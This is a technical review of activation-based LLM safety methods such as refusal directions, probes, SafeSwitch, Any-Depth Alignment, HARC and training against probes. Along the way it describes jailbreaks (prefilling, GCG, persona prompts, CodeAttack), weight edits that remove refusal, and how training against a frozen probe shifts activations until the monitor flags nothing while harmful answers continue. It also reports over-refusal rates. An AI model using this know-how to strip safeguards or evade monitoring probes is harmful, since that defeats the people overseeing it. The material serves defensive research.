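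Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse about equally often. On Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. One led to replies about not being human, another to short expressions of confusion, and others to warnings about harm or the law. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace this pattern to a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, with further features for particular styles and subjects.

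In a mixed test, removing a direction calculated from any one of the 11 kinds of refusal stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together stopped 81%. So one direction can control most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found, even though the model represents more than one kind.

Steering every activation towards refusal blocks harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, so a usable system needs a detector to trigger the steering only when needed.

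### The drop in refusal before a reasoning model answers

In a reasoning model, the refusal signal can disappear between the request and the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the signal with a linear probe. They trained the probe on 256 examples to tell refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, using the last layer's activation at the end of the reasoning. The probe was over 95% accurate on validation data. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

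In poorly aligned models, the score climbed while the model reasoned and settled at about the level of well-aligned models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Two of the models with this drop, Qwen and Llama versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, produced harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which behaved more safely, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

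Yin and colleagues call the score a measure of the intention to refuse, but their training data can't distinguish that intention from recognition of harm, because every refused example was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The high score during the reasoning might therefore mean only that the activations still contained information about harm. This reading would fit the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found information about harmfulness at the end of the request and about the decision to refuse in the template tokens. The probe had also never trained on tokens from the middle of the reasoning.

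The drop does seem connected to behaviour, though. The team used the probe to score each attention head's contribution at the closing tokens. A few heads, mostly in deep layers, pushed the score down. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the share of successful attacks to below 10%. This method is hard to use as a safeguard, because the same heads may serve other functions, later layers can compensate for the loss, and switching off too many can make the output collapse.

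The size of the drop was more useful for choosing training examples. From about 40,000 safety examples, Yin and colleagues picked the 700 on which the score fell furthest. Fine-tuning on those reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench to 3% and 5% for the two distilled models, compared with 1% and 2.5% after fine-tuning on the full set. They didn't test 700 randomly chosen examples as a baseline, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the selection.

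### SafeSwitch

SafeSwitch, the system that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, keeps the original model and adds a second way of producing output, which it uses only when a detector predicts a harmful reply. The detector has two parts, in line with the separation between harm and refusal. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. Multiplying the two gives the probability of a harmful reply. These are invented examples:

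| Situation | Request is harmful | Model will comply | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | switch to refusal |
| Harmful request that the model is already refusing | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |
| Ordinary request | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | none |

Both parts are small non-linear networks. The first reads the activation at the end of the prompt. The second reads the activation after the model has generated three tokens, because the opening words of a reply help show whether the model is complying. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination had an F1 score of over 90%. Before any tokens were generated, a single network that predicted harmful replies directly did at least 4 points worse than the two-part version.

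If the product is above 0.5, the system changes the model's final step, which normally multiplies the last activation h by an output matrix T. SafeSwitch adds a second matrix T_R, the refusal head, so the next-token probabilities become softmax((T + T_R)h). Han and colleagues trained T_R on refusals written by GPT-4 that explain why the request is a problem. (It is neither an attention head nor a safety head, since it produces text and doesn't classify anything.)

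The next table shows results for four models with and without SafeSwitch. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM contain harmful requests, and the column after them covers harmless requests that a model may mistake for harmful ones. The last column shows the share of open-ended questions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered, TrustLLM | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4 |
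|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 19.2% → 7.6% | 73.5% → 62.5% | 32.6% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 28.1% → 9.0% | 70.5% → 61.5% | 37.9% → 34.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 36.8% → 9.5% | 74.0% → 54.0% | 28.6% → 27.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 37.1% → 12.6% | 79.0% → 55.5% | 37.7% → 32.2% |

Han and colleagues' refusal head reduced harmful outputs by 85% to 91% on SORRY-Bench and by 61% to 74% on TrustLLM, so the reduction of over 80% that they report holds only for SORRY-Bench. They had trained the head on requests from both benchmarks. When they trained it only on TrustLLM, Llama still answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, a reduction of about half. That smaller reduction is probably closer to what an operator would see with unfamiliar requests.

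Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, but the share of harmless requests the models answered fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. This drop is substantial, though much smaller than when the refusal head was on all the time, which left Ministral answering only 2% of harmless requests. The detector's mistakes included flagging questions about historical events and crime-related films, and missing harmful requests placed among harmless ones.

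### Any-Depth Alignment

SafeSwitch decides after three tokens, but a reply can turn harmful later. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes a compliant opening to the model's reply, and the model continues from there, past the point where it would normally refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models.

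Their method interrupts the reply at regular intervals, such as every 25 or 100 tokens:

1. Make a temporary branch of the conversation, reusing the computation already done for the text so far.
2. Insert the assistant header, the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's reply.
3. Read the activation of one header token, usually the word "assistant" or its equivalent, with a linear probe.
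4. If the probe detects harm, stop the reply. Otherwise discard the branch and continue.

The probe's validation accuracy was over 99.5% across several model families. Probes on the last token of the reply itself did consistently worse.

The probable reason is that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse at the very beginning of a reply. The header comes just before that point, so the model learns to collect evidence there about whether to refuse. An ordinary token in the middle of a reply mainly helps to predict the next word. Inserting the header again prompts the model to reassess the conversation, which now includes the harmful reply and so contains more evidence of harm than a disguised prompt alone. When Zhang and colleagues tried other tokens, any special token from the header worked far better than a line break. In one harmful reply from Gemma, features associated with refusal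 were almost inactive throughout the text but became active at the inserted header.

A version without a probe inserts the header and checks whether the model refuses within 20 tokens. This needs no access to activations, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate in prefilling attacks from below 25% to over 95%. But it depends on the model's tendency to refuse. It worked less well on a distilled DeepSeek model, while the probe still caught nearly everything, so the header's activation contains information about harm even when the model wouldn't refuse.

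These are results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful prefilled text. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training the model to refuse mid-reply | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Inserted header, model's own refusal | 79–94% | 6.2% |
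| Inserted header, linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The prefilling results may overstate the probe's accuracy. Its harmful training examples came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with any request, while its harmless ones came from other sources. The probe could therefore have learned to recognize that model's style rather than harmfulness, and the same model also wrote the prefilled text for the test.

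Jailbreak prompts are a better test because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. Four standard attacks on Gemma succeeded more than half the time on average, and the probe reduced that rate to 2%. The low false positive rate on XSTest also suggests that the probe detects more than alarming words.

Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to generate one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to generation time. A separate safety model took almost 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token reply. Some harmful text can reach the user between checks unless the service holds it back.

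### When someone else holds the weights

SafeSwitch and Any-Depth Alignment work only for someone who controls the software that runs the model. The underlying model would still write the harmful reply without them, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the probe or the refusal head. Zhang and colleagues say that their method can't protect a model that the user controls. Such a user can also remove the model's own refusals with the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described.

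These methods are more useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. After only 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, a Gemma model that had learned to refuse in the middle of a reply stopped about 10% of 100-token prefilling attacks, down from 90%. The header probe still stopped over 99% after 1,000 steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful replies. The fine-tuning in these tests wasn't designed to fool the probe, so a customer who deliberately trained against it might weaken it more.

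Protection that stays in the weights requires changing the model. *HARC* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions.

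## Adding a safety head or an internal loss during training

Training a model on both refusal examples and a loss computed from its activations probably makes it resist jailbreaks better than training on refusal examples alone. The best evidence comes from *HARC*, which trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with and without such a loss. Adding the loss roughly halved the harmfulness of their replies to jailbreaks, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests.

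The loss in *HARC* acts directly on the direction that leads to a refusal. A safety head only learns to classify text as harmful or harmless, and there is weaker evidence that training one makes the model itself safer. The systems with the largest gains also use the head to trigger refusals while the model is writing, which would help even if training the head had left the model unchanged.

### The combined loss

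Training with a safety head minimises

L = L_language + λ·L_safety

L_language is the usual loss for predicting the next token. For each token of the target reply, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the request is harmful, the target reply is a refusal. L_safety is the head's cross-entropy on the label "harmful" or "harmless", and λ is its weight in the total loss, L_language + λL_safety. If the model gives each token of a refusal a probability of 0.5, L_language is 0.69. If the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.65, L_safety is 0.43. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is about 0.74.

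The gradient of L_safety changes the safety head and the layers below the point where the head reads the activations. Only L_language trains the layers above that point, including the final output layer. Training with a safety head can therefore make harmfulness easier to read from the activations even if the output layer does not use that information.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The head estimates the probability of harm as sigmoid(h₁). The model refuses with probability sigmoid(u·h), where the vector u represents the combined effect of the later layers. The table shows a simplified example for one harmful prompt, in which training the head raises h₁ from 1 to 4 and training on refusal examples turns u towards the h₁ axis.

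| Training | h | u | Head's probability of harm | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | (0.1, 0.995) | no head | 13% |
| Head alone | (4, −2) | (0.1, 0.995) | 98% | 17% |
| Refusal examples alone | (1, −2) | (0.6, 0.8) | no head | 27% |
| Refusal examples and head, gradient blocked | (1, −2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 73% | 27% |
| Refusal examples and head | (4, −2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 98% | 69% |

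Training the head alone makes the classifier almost certain but barely increases refusals, because u is nearly perpendicular to the direction the head reads. An overlap this small is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular.

The example also shows how a head could help. Once refusal examples have trained the later layers to use h₁, a larger h₁ produces many more refusals. Whether real models work this way has to be tested.

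### The comparison that would settle it

A study could settle the question by training four versions of one model on the same data:

- refusal examples alone
- refusal examples plus the head
- refusal examples plus the head, with the head's gradient blocked
- the head alone

Comparing refusal training with and without the head shows the total effect of adding it. Blocking the gradient from the head to the rest of the model matters most when the system also acts on the head's score at run time. The system then has a detector, but the head's loss hasn't changed the model. If this system works just as well, the developer could have used an ordinary probe. Training on the head's loss alone, without refusal examples, shows whether better detection changes the model's behaviour.

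All four versions also need tests on harmless requests and ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses everything would pass every jailbreak test. None of the main studies so far ran all four versions.

### Heads that also act while the model writes

Li and Kim (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* that ordinary refusal training dilutes the safety signal, because the same examples also teach tone, style and phrasing. They add a special classification token at the start of each input and train a safety head on that token's activation. They also change the attention rules so that this token can attend to the request that follows it and the reply's tokens can attend to the classification token.

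Training started from the base version of Llama-2-7B. The first stage was three passes over Wikipedia, with labels from a version of Llama Guard and λ = 0.01. The second stage used 29,600 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals that explained the reason.

At run time, the model recomputes the classification token as the reply grows, often at first and then less often, which adds less than 20% to the number of tokens processed. If the head flags the request at the start, the software inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model continues from there. If the head starts to flag a reply partway through and continues for up to three checks in a row, the software inserts the same words at that point.

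The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The middle column shows results with direct preference optimisation (DPO) added, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The DPO training used an additional dataset.

| Attack | Refusal examples alone | Refusal examples and DPO | Refusal examples, head and inserted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
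| Prefilled compliant opening | 92.7% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| GCG, an optimised string added to the request | 41% | 14% | 0% |
| DeepInception, a request inside nested stories | 38% | 0% | 2% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 89% | 0% | 0% |

Li and Kim therefore ran two of the four versions, refusal examples alone and refusal examples plus the head. But only the version with the head could insert a refusal partway through a reply. Any accurate detector could trigger that insertion and stop a prefilling attack. Any-Depth Alignment did something similar with a probe on an unchanged model. The table can't show whether training the head improved the model without a version that blocks the head's gradient.

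Their ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, don't settle it either. Removing either the inserted refusals or the special attention rules made results worse, but the head's gradient stayed on in both cases. Li and Kim also say that a model reverts to its original alignment when the classification token is left out of the input, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from using the head at run time.

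Training on better refusal examples comes close to the same result without a head. Li and Kim quote figures for a Llama-2 chat model that other researchers had trained on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. That training cut the success rate of 40-token prefilling attacks from 57% to 4.5%, compared with 2.1% for the model with the head. The two models had different starting points, so the head may not explain the gap between them.

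Li and Kim applied only the fine-tuning stage to Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the model lost little ability. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 92.1% to 0.4%, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.56 to 7.38 out of 10, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.1% to 58.2%. They didn't test the Llama model's helpfulness because their limited training couldn't make it as helpful as the official chat version. Their main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so the low attack success rates could partly reflect excessive refusals.

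Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, build the link between classifier and reply into the model itself. Halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they insert a module that computes a safety bit, which is 1 for a safe request and 0 for an unsafe one. The later layers receive this bit along with the ordinary activations. Training has two stages:

1. Freeze the original model and train the classifier that sets the bit. The data are 18,000 harmless instructions from one dataset and 18,000 harmful prompts from another.
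2. Freeze the classifier and the lower layers. Take 9,000 harmless instructions and pair each one with a helpful answer when the bit is 1 and with a stock refusal when it is 0. Train the connection from the bit to the later layers, and adjust those layers with LoRA.

Each prompt in the second stage appears with both replies, so only the bit determines which reply is correct. This makes the output layer use the classifier, but it also teaches the model to refuse any prompt when the bit is 0.

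The bit can also be set by hand, which separates the effect of the training from the effect of the switch. These are the results on XSTest:

| Version | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

With the bit fixed at 1, the model refuses slightly fewer unsafe prompts than it did originally. The training therefore taught the model to refuse according to the bit but didn't improve its own refusals, so the whole system can be no more reliable than the classifier. Because the original model stays frozen while the classifier trains, this setup is close to a safety head whose gradient is blocked from reaching the model, except that the model is also trained to act on the head's output.

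The classifier's safe training prompts came from one source and its unsafe prompts from another, the same weakness Wang and colleagues found in probes trained on two datasets. It separated safe and unsafe prompts perfectly on test data from those two sources. On XSTest, it classified two-thirds of the safe prompts as unsafe, including the question about killing a Python process.

Across three sets of harmful questions and four styles of attack, the safety bit reduced the average attack success rate from 24.1% to 2.2%. The rate for a comparison model was 16.6%, but Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned that model only on the helpful answers, with no refusals, so it is a poor substitute for a model trained on refusal examples alone. The comparison model did better on one of the twelve combinations, AdversarialQA questions with an added suffix, where attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against it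 and about 20% of the time against the model with the safety bit.

The safety bit also made the model much less capable. Even with the bit set to 1, accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU. Feng and colleagues attribute the loss in maths to the lack of maths in the training data and to the narrow channel that the module creates. The comparison model, trained on the same helpful answers, still scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so the module probably caused most of the loss.

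### What a detector's gradient adds

The nearest thing to a blocked-gradient test used models that accept images as well as text. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, found that these models often comply with a harmful request and point out the danger only near the end of the reply. To address this, they kept the model's weights frozen and trained a soft prompt, a set of four vectors inserted into the text as if they were tokens.

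The loss for training the soft prompt has three parts:

L = L_refusal + α·L_harmless + β·L_detector

L_refusal trains the soft prompt to produce a refusal after a harmful reply has begun, and L_harmless trains it to let a harmless answer continue normally. L_detector is the cross-entropy of a linear classifier that reads the last layer's activation at the end of the soft prompt, with β = 0.2. Its gradient passes back through the frozen model and changes the soft prompt. At run time, the detector checks the reply every 16 tokens, and the system inserts the soft prompt if the probability of harm is above 0.9.

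In one ablation, Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt without L_detector but still trained the detector, because the system needs it at run time. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. FigStep and MMSafetyBench put harmful content into images, and the adversarial images contain small changes optimised to produce harmful replies. MM-Vet measures general ability.

| Training of the soft prompt | FigStep attacks that succeed | MMSafetyBench attacks that succeed | Adversarial images that succeed | MM-Vet score |
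|---|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 79.7% | 72.1% | 98.1% | 31.4 |
| Without the detector's loss | 9.1% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 30.3 |
| Without the loss on harmless answers | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 28.7 |
| All three losses | 1.4% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 31.0 |

Training without the detector's loss achieves 85% to 96% of the total reduction in successful attacks. Adding that loss removes 58% to 85% of the attacks that still succeed. Leaving out the harmless answers gives the lowest attack success rates, but also the lowest MM-Vet score.

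The gain from the detector's loss has two possible explanations. Tang and colleagues suggest that the loss separates harmful and harmless activations more clearly, so the model is better at identifying what to refuse. But the detector also controls when the system inserts the soft prompt. Training could have made the detector more accurate, so that the system inserts the prompt in more of the right places, even if the prompt itself is no better at producing refusals. An experimenter could test this by inserting the soft prompts trained with and without the loss at the same fixed points and comparing the refusals.

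Tang and colleagues also trained an ordinary soft prompt on the same data and placed it once, at the start of the input, with no detector. On LLaVA, 3.9% of attacks on the harmful benchmarks succeeded with this prompt, compared with 3.2% with the full system. With adversarial images, 61.8% succeeded with the prompt, compared with 3.6% with the full system. So training on the refusal examples seems to be enough for familiar kinds of attack, while checking during the reply helps against a new kind.

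The full system increased refusals of harmless requests from 0.5% to 1.8% on LLaVA, from 11.9% to 14.7% on MiniGPTv2 and from 1.4% to 4.6% on Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score also fell from 59.0 to 55.8. The ablation doesn't include refusal rates for harmless requests, so part of the improvement from the detector's loss could come from the system being more cautious.

Letting a detector's gradient update the model can also improve the detector. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compared ordinary linear probes with probes that have a LoRA adapter, using both to detect invented names and other made-up details as the model was writing. In long answers, the linear probes had an AUROC above 0.85, and the probes with an adapter scored above 0.89. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probes with an adapter caught 68% of the invented details in one of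 the two main models and 72% in the other.

An adapter trained jointly with a probe can also change how the model writes. It might make the model hedge more or name fewer people and places, and either change could reduce hallucinations. AUROC doesn't measure these changes, so a proper test would count false statements, hedges and unanswered questions with the adapter on and off. Similarly, a higher AUROC for harm after joint training doesn't mean that the model refuses more.

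### Training the refusal direction as well

With a safety head, the rest of the model still has to turn the harm signal into a refusal. *HARC* instead trains the harmfulness and refusal directions together. Its forerunner, circuit breakers (2024), trains a model to move its activations for harmful inputs away from their original values.

The method uses both directions because jailbreaks affect them differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that assign the model an unrestricted persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, had the opposite effect. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, lowered both signals to about the level of harmless prompts. Once the model started writing the harmful reply, both signals became strong again with the persona prompts and PAIR, but recovered only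 partly with CodeAttack.

*HARC* therefore uses directions from two places, the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

L_harmful = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal)

where p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the activation and each direction. Suppose a jailbreak gives p_harm = 0.4 and p_refusal = −0.1. The loss is then 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, with most of it coming from the missing refusal signal. Once both similarities reach 0.5, the loss is zero and training stops pushing them. For a harmless prompt the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refusal), which pushes both signals down to zero.

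Training links the two directions by pushing both signals to be high on one set of prompts and low on another. This formula has no term that links them explicitly.

The total loss also includes cross-entropy on refusal texts and a KL anchor on harmless conversations, which has ten times the weight of each of the other terms. Training updates only a LoRA adapter. Because training changes the directions, the software recalculates them every 200 steps and mixes 30% of the new direction with 70% of the old one.

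*HARC* added the parts of the loss one by one. The next table gives the average harmfulness of replies to three kinds of jailbreak, rated by GPT-4o and rescaled to run from 0 (clear refusal) to 1 (full compliance). It also gives the share of safe XSTest prompts each model refused.

| Training loss | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, safe prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, safe prompts refused |
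|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal texts | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal texts and KL anchor | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, plus prompt directions | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus reply directions | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| The same, plus both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Training with refusal texts and the KL anchor is the fair baseline for training that also adds the directions, because everything else stays the same. Adding both sets of directions lowered the harmfulness score by 48% on Llama and 57% on Qwen. Refusals of safe prompts also fell, though by only about seven prompts on Llama, so the lower scores don't come from refusing more of everything. No classifier acts at run time, so the improvement has to come from the changed model.

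Prompt directions alone worked as well against jailbreaks as both sets of directions on Llama, and slightly better on Qwen. Using both sets helped most clearly on harmless requests.

These results cover training on refusal examples with and without an internal loss. They don't include training on the directions without refusal texts, which would show whether the internal loss can produce refusals by itself. A blocked-gradient version would add nothing, because *HARC* has no separate head and blocking the gradient would remove the internal loss. Each row of the ablation comes from a single training run, although three runs of the full method gave similar results.

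The wider comparison adds a fourth jailbreak and several other methods. On Llama, DPO reached a lower harmfulness score than *HARC* (0.067 versus 0.092) but refused 49% of safe XSTest prompts. Following *HARC* with DPO lowered Llama's score to 0.015 but raised Qwen's from 0.133 to 0.260, so the two methods don't always combine well. Average ability across five benchmarks barely changed after training, going from 0.668 to 0.670 on Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 on Qwen.

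The method reduced harmfulness in larger models but also made them refuse more harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-70B, harmfulness fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while refusals on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. On Qwen2.5-72B, harmfulness fell from 0.523 to 0.148, and CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The claim that the method doesn't increase over-refusal therefore holds better for the smaller models. The larger models also had no comparison with refusal texts alone.

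CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to defend against. Its score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. A likely reason is that the training data contained no such attacks, and their activations look like those of harmless prompts. *HARC* instead claims that the loss produces almost no gradient when an activation is nearly perpendicular to both directions. That can't be right, because a cosine similarity changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular.

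Someone with access to the weights could also remove the protection by fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples, roughly as many as it takes to undo ordinary refusal training. *HARC* suggests that changing only a small part of the activation space helps preserve the model's abilities but also makes the change easier to reverse. The paper did not test attackers who know about the method and design prompts to keep both signals low.

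### A loss aimed at false refusals

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, designed an internal loss that doesn't use harmfulness labels. It is meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which they argue come partly from repetitive training data. In one safety dataset, 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. A model can learn the standard refusal phrases quickly and then use them too often.

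When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on mixtures with different shares of safety data, its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with safety data alone. The repetitive refusals can explain only some of these false refusals, since the rate was already 63% without any safety examples.

Their added loss measures how the activations spread out. It uses singular values σⱼ, whose squares are proportional to the variance of the activations along each main direction, sorted from largest to smallest:

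L_variance = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

If the squares are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and k = 2, the loss is −0.8. If they change to 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to −0.9. Training therefore rewards activations that vary along only a few directions.

Liu and colleagues' abstract describes the loss as a penalty on concentrated variance, which they associate with false refusals. But the formula rewards concentration, and the description of the method matches the formula.

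The reported results are still good. On XSTest, where a higher score means fewer false refusals, the model improved from 0.51 to 0.86, while the best of four other methods reached 0.78. Its score on HarmBench, where higher means safer, rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Its MMLU score stayed at 0.42, and its GSM8K score rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

Liu and colleagues compared training with and without the added loss, so the improvement probably comes from it, but the theory doesn't explain why. A simpler explanation may be that any term limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model reduces false refusals. The KL anchor in *HARC* also cut them by more than two-thirds on both models, and it isn't based on a theory about variance. Testing the two terms on the same model would show whether the variance loss adds anything.

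### Rewarding agreement between the head and the text

A safety head can also contribute to a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) does this for reasoning models, with the aim of preventing unsafe reasoning that ends in a safe answer. One part of the reward is

R = 1 − |p_head − p_text|

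where p_head is the head's estimate, from the model's final activation, that the reply is safe, and p_text is a separate judge's estimate from the text. If the judge gives 0.95 and the head gives 0.2, the reward is only 0.25. If both give 0.95, it is 1.

The reward is also 1 if both give 0.1, because the formula measures agreement, not safety. Training therefore needs another signal to make the model write safe text, such as a separate reward or refusal examples. This differs from training in which the probe's score is the only safety signal.

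*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* offers a proof that the agreement reward rules out "superficial safety alignment", which it defines as safe text combined with a clearly different score from the head. The proof assumes that the judge stays fixed and that small changes in the activations produce only small changes in the head's score. But the definition equates the head's score with the safety of the model's reasoning, so a model could also earn the reward by evading the head while its reasoning stays as unsafe as before.

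## Using the probe's score as the training target

The agreement reward needs both a safety head and a judge that reads the text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, uses the probe's score as the only safety signal in training, with no judge, refusal examples or preference data. Models trained against a frozen probe still gave usable harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe, harmful help fell sharply, in several tests to almost nothing. But the models hardly ever learned to refuse openly, and 400 ordinary conversations were enough to undo the protection.

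In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a sycophancy probe's score from a reward model's rating and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 answers. They did not train the language model's weights. Other groups later trained models on toxicity probes and lie detectors.

### One training step

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers wanted to know whether a probe can make an unsafe model safe, so they started with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose refusal direction they had removed with Heretic, a program that automates the weight edit of Arditi and colleagues. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had never learned to refuse.

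They trained the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, giving every token the label of the answer it came from. Then they repeated this loop 50 times:

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests, which come from other datasets.
2. The software reads the activation at layer 19 for every token of those answers.
3. The probe gives each token a score z, where a positive score means harmful.
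4. The gradient of the loss passes through the scores into a LoRA adapter on the model. The probe stays fixed during this step.
5. The software runs the 1,500 BeaverTails answers through the changed model and trains the probe a little further on the new activations. With a frozen probe, this step is left out.

The loss for one token, max(0, 1 + z), is a hinge loss. A token that scores 2 has a loss of 3, a token on the boundary has a loss of 1, and a token that scores −0.5 has a loss of 0.5. The gradient pushes the activation directly against w with constant strength until the score reaches −1, where the gradient becomes zero. The gradient of cross-entropy never reaches zero, but training Mistral with cross-entropy gave almost the same results.

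The total loss is the average over all tokens plus β times the KL anchor. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. This adds 0.9 to the loss for Llama, where β is 4, and 3.6 for Mistral, where β is 16.

The anchor covers only harmless instructions, so it neither limits how much the model's answers to harmful requests can change nor requires them to make sense.

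### One probe or sixteen

A single linear probe divides activation space into a harmful half and a harmless half. The study also trained against sets of 16 probes, which together define a many-sided harmless region. A token counts as harmful if any of the 16 gives it a positive score. The loss is the sum of the 16 hinge losses, so it is zero only when every probe scores the token at −1 or lower. For example, if three of the probes give a token scores of 0.4, −0.2 and −2, they add 1.4, 0.8 and 0 to the loss.

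The researchers fit such a set by requiring all 16 probes to pass each harmless token and assigning each harmful token to one probe that must flag it. Different probes can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm. In the main version, the probes read features that a small non-linear layer computes from the activation, which allows curved boundaries.

The number of probes seems to matter little. On Mistral, sets of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 probes gave overlapping trade-offs between harmfulness and ability, with 64 slightly ahead. The single linear probe did about as well.

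### Why a frozen probe fails

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the probe is w = (1, 0) with b = 0, so the score is the first number. The table shows four invented answers before and after training, which subtracts 4 from the first number of every activation. The last column uses a probe updated after the shift, with the same w but b = 4.

| Answer | Activation before | Score (loss) before | Activation after | Frozen probe, score (loss) | Updated probe, score (loss) |
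|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 1) | 2 (3) | (−2, 1) | −2 (0) | 2 (3) |
| Harmful | (3, −1) | 3 (4) | (−1, −1) | −1 (0) | 3 (4) |
| Harmless | (−2, 1) | −2 (0) | (−6, 1) | −6 (0) | −2 (0) |
| Harmless | (−3, −1) | −3 (0) | (−7, −1) | −7 (0) | −3 (0) |

The average loss on the frozen probe falls from 1.75 to zero, so further training against the probe has no effect. Every activation has moved by the same amount, so the averages of the two groups are still 5 apart, and the later layers can adjust for the shift and keep producing the same text.

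Something very similar happened in the real model. During the first five steps of training against a frozen probe, Llama's activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together in the direction opposite to w. Eventually the probe flagged none of the harmful answers, although the two groups were as easy to separate as before. A probe whose threshold moved with the activations would still have worked.

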